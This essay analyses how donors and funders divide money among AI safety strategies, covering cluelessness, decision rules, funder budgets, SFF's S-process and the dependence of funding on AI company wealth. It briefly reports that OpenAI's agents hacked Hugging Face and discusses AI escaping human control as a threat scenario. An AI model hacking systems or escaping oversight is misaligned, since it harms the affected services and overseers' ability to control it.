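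The formula can also make an option look worse as the claims made for it grow. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error as large as X, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Toby Ord replied that donors should adjust their estimates, but that the bell-shaped prior behind this result is wrong for such cases. A bell curve makes extreme values almost impossible, so if a few opportunities really are thousands of times better than the rest, the formula will discard them.

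In AI safety, the correction most reduces estimates that rest on long chains of guesses, such as those behind the case for a worldwide halt. It also gives programmes a reason to measure their results. If a training programme compared the applicants it accepted with those it narrowly rejected, it would estimate its effect with less error, and a donor could then discount a good result less.

### Consequences nobody can weigh

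Karnofsky's correction assumes that a donor can assign some number to each option. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what happens when nobody knows how to weigh the most important consequences.

Ordinary unpredictability does not make the estimates untrustworthy, because unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out in the expected value. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and so change history. But for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does.

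Greaves worries about cases where the arguments on both sides are real but too different to compare, so they do not simply cancel. Bednets, for instance, save children's lives and may also affect the size of the population. Some people have serious reasons to think a larger population would be good, and others have serious reasons to think it would be bad. All three AI strategies raise the same problem. Alignment research may make AI safer or help companies sell it sooner, advocacy may win good laws or provoke a race, and training programmes may train people who join safety teams or people who build more capable models.

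One way to represent such uncertainty is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence allows any probability from 20 to 60 percent that a campaign will backfire. Success would remove two units of risk, and backfiring would add two. The campaign's expected benefit then ranges from 1.2 units, if the probability of backfiring is 20 percent, to −0.4 units, if it is 60 percent. A research grant that is sure to remove 0.3 units is worse than the campaign in the first case and better in the second.

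Under the most liberal rule that Greaves considers, a donor may choose either option, because neither is better on every probability in the set. This would still be true if the grant were slightly better and removed 0.4 units. Under a stricter rule, neither option is permitted, because each is worse on some probability. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that the liberal rule is in tension with many of the cause rankings that effective altruists have proposed.

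DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, goes further. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find that it had the higher expected value.
2. If people's understanding of those consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
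3. Their understanding is that coarse, because many possible consequences have not occurred to anybody, and past discoveries have often turned an apparently good action into a bad one.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. People may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies in August 2026. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays but did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even someone who accepts a set of probabilities can reject actions that are not best under any of them. One judge replied that this is weak support for the actions that remain. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best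 under one set of beliefs but terrible under another, which would favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

DiGiovanni's argument applies to all three strategies, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also concerns consequences across the whole universe, while a donor who mainly wants to stop people alive today from dying in an AI catastrophe has far fewer to consider. DiGiovanni accepts that people can justify comparisons on a limited scale if they understand how a strategy works and have seen similar ones succeed. People working on AI safety have some of that understanding but very little track record to draw on.

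### Risk estimates as a guide to policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. Insurers have data on car accidents, and astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and no reliable theory predicts it.

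A forecaster's record does not help much either, because it is weak evidence of how well they forecast very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better one scored higher under a common scoring rule. Roughly a hundred thousand would be enough if they forecast the same events, but nobody could collect that many forecasts about catastrophes.

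Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is mainly a problem for governance work, since a legislator has to justify a restriction to the companies and citizens it burdens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may be useful to private decision-makers, a group that would include most donors.

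Critics make two main replies. A reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would make things worse. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of Metaculus defends probabilities because they let people check who has been right about AI progress. This defence works better for forecasts about the next few years than for forecasts about extinction.

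Others say that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because every choice implies some. Suppose a donor can fund research that is certain to remove 0.002 percentage points of risk, or a campaign that will remove 0.01 points if a bill passes and nothing if it fails. A donor who picks the campaign to reduce risk is acting as if the bill has at least a 20 percent chance of passing. If the donor writes that number down, other people can challenge it.

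DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give anyone a reason to choose one option over the other. A donor could pick the campaign by tossing a coin, and that would not be evidence about the bill's chances. The 20 percent is still useful because it shows what the donor would have to believe, but working backwards from the choice does not provide any evidence for that belief.

### Four ways to choose anyway

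There are several proposed rules for decisions like these, and the invented figures below show how the rules differ. The figures are the units of risk that $10m would remove in each of three scenarios that Anthropic described in 2023. In the easy scenario, existing methods are nearly enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a great deal of research but is achievable. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and the priority is to prove this and stop its development.

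| Use of the money | Easy | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Campaign for a halt | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Training programme | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Half to research, half to the campaign | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Anthropic planned for all three scenarios instead of betting on one. A donor who did the same would fund alignment research for the intermediate scenario, governance for the pessimistic one, and tests that might show which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist, so those tests could fail to detect it in time. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which gives a donor less reason to rely on the company to hold back in the pessimistic scenario.

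Karnofsky proposed **worldview diversification** in 2016 for what is now Coefficient Giving. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that makes one kind of giving look best. The funder sets aside a substantial share of the money for each plausible worldview and spends it as someone who held that worldview would. One share might go to alignment research, another to a campaign for a halt and a third to training people for a slower transition. The funder does not have to convert the benefits of these grants into a common unit.

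But the funder has to decide what counts as a separate worldview. Greaves describes the same difficulty with probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give red a one in two chance, because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller chance, because there are many colours. Similarly, suppose a funder gives equal shares to "alignment is hard" and "alignment is easy". If it then splits the first into "hard but possible" and "impossible", and gives all three views equal shares, the total for "alignment is hard" rises from a half to two-thirds even though the evidence has not changed.

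**Robustness.** A cautious donor might look for an option that does reasonably well on every plausible model. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends a related approach, in which people are more hesitant to act on reasoning they are less sure of. In the table, the training programme is the safest single option because it removes at least one unit of risk in every scenario, while each of the others removes none in at least one. But splitting the money between research and the campaign removes more risk than the training programme in all three scenarios. Thornley's essay relies on the same logic. A donor should therefore check whether a combination of bolder options beats the safe one. With different figures, training could be one of the bolder options.

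In policy, robustness favours measures that would be worth having even if the risk from AI turned out to be small. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves against cyberattacks. They consider restrictions on who can have powerful AI brittle, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat them. They also say both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research.

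Whether a policy is robust depends on which scenarios the donor includes. Better DNA screening would help against a terrorist but might do little against a superintelligent system that had escaped human control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people could keep advanced AI under control without aligning it. If the AI Futures Project is right, a set of policies that includes neither alignment nor limits on development would fail in the worst scenario.

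**Buying information first.** A donor can also pay to learn more before choosing. If the three scenarios in the table are equally likely, research and the campaign each remove 4.7 units of risk on average. A donor who knew the scenario in advance could pick the better option each time and remove 8 on average, so that knowledge would be worth buying even if it cost 40 percent of the budget. A study that could identify the intermediate scenario but not tell the easy one from the pessimistic one would bring the average to 6.7. If the study also took a year, and there was a 25 percent chance that transformative AI arrived before it ended, the average would fall to 5, barely more than the 4.7 from choosing now.

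Information is also worthless if it would not change the decision, and Cook found that small changes in a timeline forecast are worth little for this reason. But some important beliefs are easy to change. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* suggests that people's best guesses about hard questions would often shift after an hour or a week of thought, and that people spend too much time on easier, less important questions. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) argues that people can estimate how likely they are to have missed something and keep thinking until that chance is low enough. DiGiovanni doubts that even waiting is clearly safe, since a donor who saves money may miss an urgent opportunity.

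This rule favours evaluations and the parts of governance that help officials learn. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to hire experts, gather information from AI companies and create flexible legal powers now, but avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary. They think these institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will be too late to respond well. They also argue that the stakes justify a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. Ecosystem-building could supply the experts these institutions need. A donor following this rule would hold back from funding a campaign for a permanent ban.

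Winter and Bullock oppose such bans anyway, and their plan depends on a government acting once the evidence arrives. Advocates of a halt expect that evidence to come too late or to be too ambiguous to persuade anyone.

### Who needs to diversify

These rules often lead a funder to spread money across strategies, but a small donor may do more good by choosing just one, because other people are already funding the rest. Under the logarithmic rule, the good done by the next dollar is a strategy's productivity, k, divided by its current budget. The figures below are invented, with budgets in millions of dollars.

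| Strategy | k | Current budget | Good done by the next $1m | Best division of the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 5 | 600 | 0.008 | 500 |
| Ecosystem-building | 3 | 300 | 0.010 | 300 |
| Governance | 2 | 100 | 0.020 | 200 |

A donor with $100,000 should give all of it to governance. The gift increases the governance budget by only 0.1 percent, so governance is still the best option afterwards. Dividing the gift equally among the three strategies would do about a third less good. The concentrated gift brings the field's total spending closer to the best division.

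The same reasoning holds for a donor with up to $100m to give. Once the donor has given $100m, the governance budget reaches $200m, and another dollar does as much good in ecosystem-building as in governance. A funder that controlled the whole $1bn would have to spread it across the strategies, because each strategy's returns fall as its budget grows. The best division would be $500m, $300m and $200m, even if the funder were certain about every figure in the table. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, is much closer to that funder's position than to the small donor's.

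The argument for concentrating donations on one strategy depends on what other donors do. If 1,000 people each gave $200,000 to governance because they had all seen the same table, governance funding would grow by $200m, and the second $100m would have done more good spread across the strategies. A large funder might also offset a small donor's gift by giving less to the same organisation, so it helps to look for good projects that the large funder will not support.

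Concentrating also leaves a small donor fully exposed to the optimiser's curse, because the whole gift goes to the option with the highest estimate. It would be better to shrink each estimate according to its likely error and then fund whichever option ranks highest. Spreading the money over options with lower estimates would not solve the problem. But if the donor still cannot tell which option ranks highest after shrinking the estimates, splitting the gift has no disadvantage that the donor can identify.

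## How funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1bn in 2026, more than the combined total of all the other funders in Manifund's November 2026 bulletin on AI safety. Because it gives so much, it has to divide its money between strategies.

### Who gives how much

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects directly, describes many of its figures as best guesses. The table shows the six largest funders.

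| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its staff's posts |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI | $0 | $250m | A guess, based on $130m of grants that it was preparing in June and had not listed by November |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
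| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | Its upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Its published recommendations |

Seven smaller funders add about $138m, bringing the 2026 total to about $1.85bn, more than three times what Manifund counts for 2025. The real total is lower because some money is counted twice, such as Coefficient Giving's funding of BlueDot, which makes its own grants. Even so, funding has grown sharply. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a best guess of less than $5bn for all philanthropic funding of the field up to mid-2026.

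There are also fewer independent sources of money than funders. Moskovitz, who backs Coefficient Giving, provided $29m of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5m into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform.

### How much each strategy gets

Nobody publishes a reliable split between technical work, governance and ecosystem-building. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $351m in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building together, and gives no separate figure for policy. Its public database is incomplete. Manifund found only $324m there for Coefficient Giving's entire main AI fund in 2025, and did not find the 2026 grant to Resolution.

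The large grants that Coefficient Giving and its grantees have announced offer a rough substitute.

| Recipient | Amount | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Up to $160m | Technical |
| Redwood Research | More than $70m over two years | Technical |
| Epoch AI | $68m over three years | Data on AI progress, which people use in all three strategies |
| Kairos | $50m over two years | Ecosystem-building |
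| BlueDot | $25.6m over three years | Ecosystem-building |
| An institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10m | Ecosystem-building, by drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |

About 60 percent of this $384m is for technical work and 22 percent is for ecosystem-building. The other 18 percent, for Epoch AI, could count under any heading. None of the six grants is mainly for policy research or advocacy, but policy groups rarely need grants this large because they need little computing power, so the list probably makes governance look more neglected than it is. The labels are also rough. For example, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and regulators can use those findings as much as researchers can.

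Several other funders lean towards governance. Tallinn, the investor behind SFF's giving, wants to support liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Astralis pays for policy work in Europe and Asia. It and Macroscopic have together offered about $10m for projects on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

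If SFF, Astralis and Macroscopic spent everything on governance, which they won't, their spending would be about a seventh of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving's policy grants would be extra, and outsiders don't know how large they are. Dickens relies on an estimate that implementation gets less than a tenth as much money as research. That estimate could therefore be right, but these figures can't confirm it. The figures also omit political donations, such as Anthropic's $20m donation to Public First Action.

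Funders who agree on supporting governance work may still disagree about which kind. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work. A funder with this view would rather pay for policy staff than for a public campaign to halt AI.

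### Staff who look for grants

Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grants through their own research instead of waiting for applications. They look for the most important and neglected problems and turn down many good proposals to concentrate on the grants they consider most promising. Most of the AI teams cover one theme each and try to plan for transformative AI arriving either soon or later. Since last year, a separate team has worked only on what to do if it arrives within a few years.

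Coefficient Giving's staff also approve grants faster now. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The $10m for Tsimerman's institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Most of the funder's catastrophic-risk grants above $20m date from this year.

The case for this haste depends partly on timelines. If transformative AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving each year, a three-month delay reduces a project's chance of being ready in time by about 7 percent. If the annual chance is 5 percent, the reduction is about 1 percent. A longer investigation is worthwhile only if it improves the choice of grants by more than that, which seems plausible for a $100m grant to a new organisation and less plausible for a small renewal.

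Staff time limits what this method can do. By Manifund's count, 43 of Coefficient Giving's grants staff work on AI-focused teams, so each has to place about $23m this year. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there when it was called Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grant-makers had already held back its technical giving then. He added that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding.

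Relying on one funder's staff also means that their blind spots affect the whole field. Greenblatt argued in *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had underfunded capacity-building and had hired many of the best people in that area to make grants, which he thought was less useful. He now works at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funds heavily, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate. The $50m for Kairos suggests that funding for capacity-building has since increased.

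Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of its grants, declines to support. A smaller donor who funds one of these is unlikely to be replacing money that Good Ventures would have given.

### Regranting

A funder can also regrant, which means giving someone else a budget and letting them choose the recipients. SFF does this on the largest scale, through about 40 "Speculators" who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away quickly. Their combined budget is about $20m, up from $4m when the programme began.

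Speculators have influence beyond their own budgets. A Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place in SFF's next main round, and more than 95 percent of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. An applicant without a Speculator's support will therefore rarely reach the main round, which is slower and much larger.

Regranting lets people act on views that a central staff might reject. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an individual grant-maker who plans mostly to give less than $50,000 at a time calls evaluations "massively overinvested" and considers most interpretability research harmful to fund. The field benefits from having someone who can act on these views if they are right, and loses little if they are wrong. Regranting is riskier when a project could do serious harm, such as a publicity stunt that turns legislators against AI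 safety, because only one regrantor out of 40 has to be enthusiastic for the project to be funded.

The method does not remove the shortage of people who can judge projects. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the research nonprofit has $12m from Open Philanthropy to grant, but considers only researchers whom established experts nominate, because it can't evaluate more. Relying on nominations saves time but favours people who already know those experts.

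BlueDot avoids some of the problem by keeping most grants very small, because a mistake on one costs less than a careful investigation would. By November it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and decisions took five days on average.

### How the S-process works

SFF makes its main grants with the S-process, which uses marginal value directly. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation, and how fast that value would fall as the organisation got more money. The money then goes wherever the next dollar does the most good.

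Suppose an evaluator has $1.5m to divide between two organisations. The next dollar to A is worth 1 at first, and its value falls steadily to 0 once A has $1m. The next dollar to B is worth 0.6 at first and falls to 0 at $3m. With a in millions of dollars for A and b for B:

- Marginal value of A = 1 − a
- Marginal value of B = 0.6 − 0.2b

The first $400,000 all goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than 0.6. After that, the value of the next dollar has to stay equal for A and B as it falls. A's value falls five times as fast per dollar, so A gets one-sixth of each further dollar and B gets five-sixths. Once all the money is allocated, A has about $0.58m and B about $0.92m, and the next dollar to either would be worth about 0.42.

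The table compares this with simpler rules. The last column measures the total good done, in millions of dollars spent at A's starting value.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise the marginal values | $0.58m | $0.92m | 0.88 |
| Split the money evenly | $0.75m | $0.75m | 0.86 |
| Give A all it can use, then fund B | $1m | $0.5m | 0.78 |
| Give everything to B | $0 | $1.5m | 0.68 |

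Many committees rank the organisations and fund the best one in full, which loses about 12 percent of the value here. An even split loses only 2 percent, so the extra work is worthwhile mainly when organisations differ more than these two do.

The evaluator can divide the money without knowing how much risk either organisation removes, because multiplying every value by ten would leave the division unchanged. This avoids the hardest part of pricing risk, but the evaluator must still guess how much money each organisation can use. If B's value fell to 0 at $1m instead of $3m, A's share would rise from $0.58m to $0.81m.

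### Evaluators who disagree

Now suppose two evaluators have $0.75m each. The first has the views above. The second agrees about B but thinks A is worthless.

If the second evaluator gives first, it gives B $0.75m. The first evaluator sees that B already has most of what it thinks B should get, so it gives $0.58m to A and $0.17m to B. The totals are what the first evaluator would have chosen alone with the full $1.5m, so the second evaluator's opinion has made no difference. If the first evaluator gives first, A ends up with only $0.46m. Both would therefore prefer to go last.

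Real funders have the same incentive to wait, and good projects can go without money while they do. Lightcone Commons, whose team helped build the S-process software, deals with this by making funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much they are giving in that round. If one is giving $30m and another $10m, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project, so neither gains by letting the other pay first.

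Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2 percent of the money that donors allocate through them, and shows donors each evaluator's past recommendations. The fee pays for work that evaluators often do in their spare time, but it gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. The platform's first round attracted about $45m, compared with the $15m to $25m that its founders originally expected.

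### SFF's 2026 round

SFF's main 2026 round recommended $63.13m across 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of SFF's estimate. Tallinn provided $34.10m and Moskovitz the rest. The round had three tracks, each with its own evaluators.

| Source of the recommendation | Estimate beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom track | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness track | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
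| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | $10.40m |
| Total | $14m to $28m | $63.13m |

The last source, which is not a person, seems from its name to be an average of the human evaluators' judgements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists it alongside the tracks as a separate part of each grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had planned the main track as the largest, with six of the twelve evaluators, but the freedom track got more than twice as much money. Every eligible application went to all three tracks, so the freedom track's evaluators did not have better applicants to choose from. The final numbers combine inputs from funders and evaluators, so the more likely explanation is that the two funders gave more weight to those evaluators' judgements, though SFF has not said so. The tracks also don't correspond to the three strategies,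 so these totals don't show whether SFF moved towards governance or away from it.

The round also caused a dispute. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises SFF's rounds, admitted that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go through. The company says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

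The company asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 contested grant proposals. It has named four of the organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. It says the panel had no power to make decisions, and that earlier messages wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants.

Some check of this kind is reasonable, because when evaluators control separate shares of the money, a project needs only one strong supporter, however harmful the others think it is. But panel members work in the same field as the applicants and may compete with them for donors, so keeping most of the members' names secret makes their advice harder to trust. The rule about inflaming debate also affects advocacy far more than technical research, so a funder that applies it strictly will shift money away from advocacy without having compared the two strategies.

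### When money is no longer the scarcest thing

Much more money may soon be available. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81bn at an initial valuation of $1.5tn. The company has promised a public benefit fund 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75bn at that valuation. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

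Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field's 2026 budget would roughly double.

Much less money might reach AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic mentions AI's effect on jobs as a possible use of its fund, and plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give AI safety about 0.2 percent of its roughly $130bn stake this year. Donors have also been disappointed before, and *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) notes that the effective altruism movement is still recovering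 from the collapse of FTX.

Under the logarithmic rule, if every strategy's budget doubled, the next dollar would do half as much good in each, and their ranking would stay the same. But the new money is unlikely to spread evenly. Anthropic says nobody will use its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. If budgets for technical work and ecosystem-building doubled while advocacy's budget did not change, an extra dollar for advocacy would become twice as valuable relative to an extra dollar for either of the other two. Donors who can legally and comfortably pay for political work would then have more reason to do so.

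Funders also need grant-makers to distribute the money. If each new grant-maker handles $30m a year, an extra $2bn would require about 67 more. That would more than double the current number worldwide, which *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts at 30 to 60.

However, crediting each extra grant-maker with the full $30m would be wrong, because most of that money would only be delayed without them. If the delay would be a year, and transformative AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving in that year, hiring the grant-maker saves the equivalent of $7.5m. If the chance is 5 percent, the saving is $1.5m. Either figure is far more than a salary, so training or recruiting grant-makers looks like a good use of money as long as the shortage lasts. Most of the evidence for the shortage comes from grant-makers and the organisations they fund, including 80,000 Hours.

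Coefficient Giving also thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which is one reason for Project Tailwind, its search for founders. Small projects, though, have been short of money. In a $1m round run by grantmaking.ai, a new initiative at Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the money covered only 33. Funding the other 58 at the same average size would have cost about $1.8m, roughly a thousandth of what the field expects to receive this year. Lightcone Commons also receives applications from grantmaking.ai, so some of the 58 may have been funded there.

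A donor who can judge small projects personally may do more good per dollar than one who gives to a large fund. A new $50m organisation may struggle to find a leader no matter how many donors want to support it. Ecosystem-building helps most here if it produces founders, managers and grant-makers. Paying for more junior researchers would do little to relieve the shortage of leaders or of people who can judge small projects.

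### Money that depends on AI companies

In October 2026, Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), a list of questions for a summit on AI safety strategy. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10 percent estimate from Claude and would have guessed higher.

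Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Chen suspects that both have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could therefore shrink the budgets of Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons at the same time, just after many organisations had relied on larger grants to hire staff.

Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI progress stalled. That is probably true of emergency work. But slower progress would make long projects more valuable, since an eight-year training programme would be much more likely to finish in time. A crash would leave the field short of money for the work that had just become most worthwhile. Organisations that expect to need their staff for a decade have a good reason to build reserves now.

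The dependence could also affect what funders are willing to support. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Redwood, for example, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, relies on Coefficient Giving. An evaluator in this position might hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt its donors' investments. Advocates of a halt have a harder problem, because success would probably wipe out much of their donors' wealth.

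So far the field's main funders have not acted as if they were protecting their shares in AI companies. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches, either of which could cost AI investors a fortune. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its support for Epoch AI, and it greatly expanded Redwood's funding after Redwood examined a leading company's failures. But outsiders can see only the grants that funders made, not the proposals that people never submitted for fear of offending a donor.

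Funders have taken some steps to reduce this conflict of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. They want their policy grants to be independent of any financial interest in the companies those policies would affect. Coefficient Giving expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Donating the shares removes the motive to protect those investments but does not change how much of the original donors' fortunes depends on AI.

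Astralis goes further, refusing money not only from major AI companies and their employees but also from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It also says that no single donor dominates its pool. This makes it well suited to fund groups that audit or campaign against those companies, and it is considering work on company oversight. But its target for 2026 is only about a twentieth of what the whole field expects to receive, and its donor rules exclude the people most likely to have large new fortunes to give.
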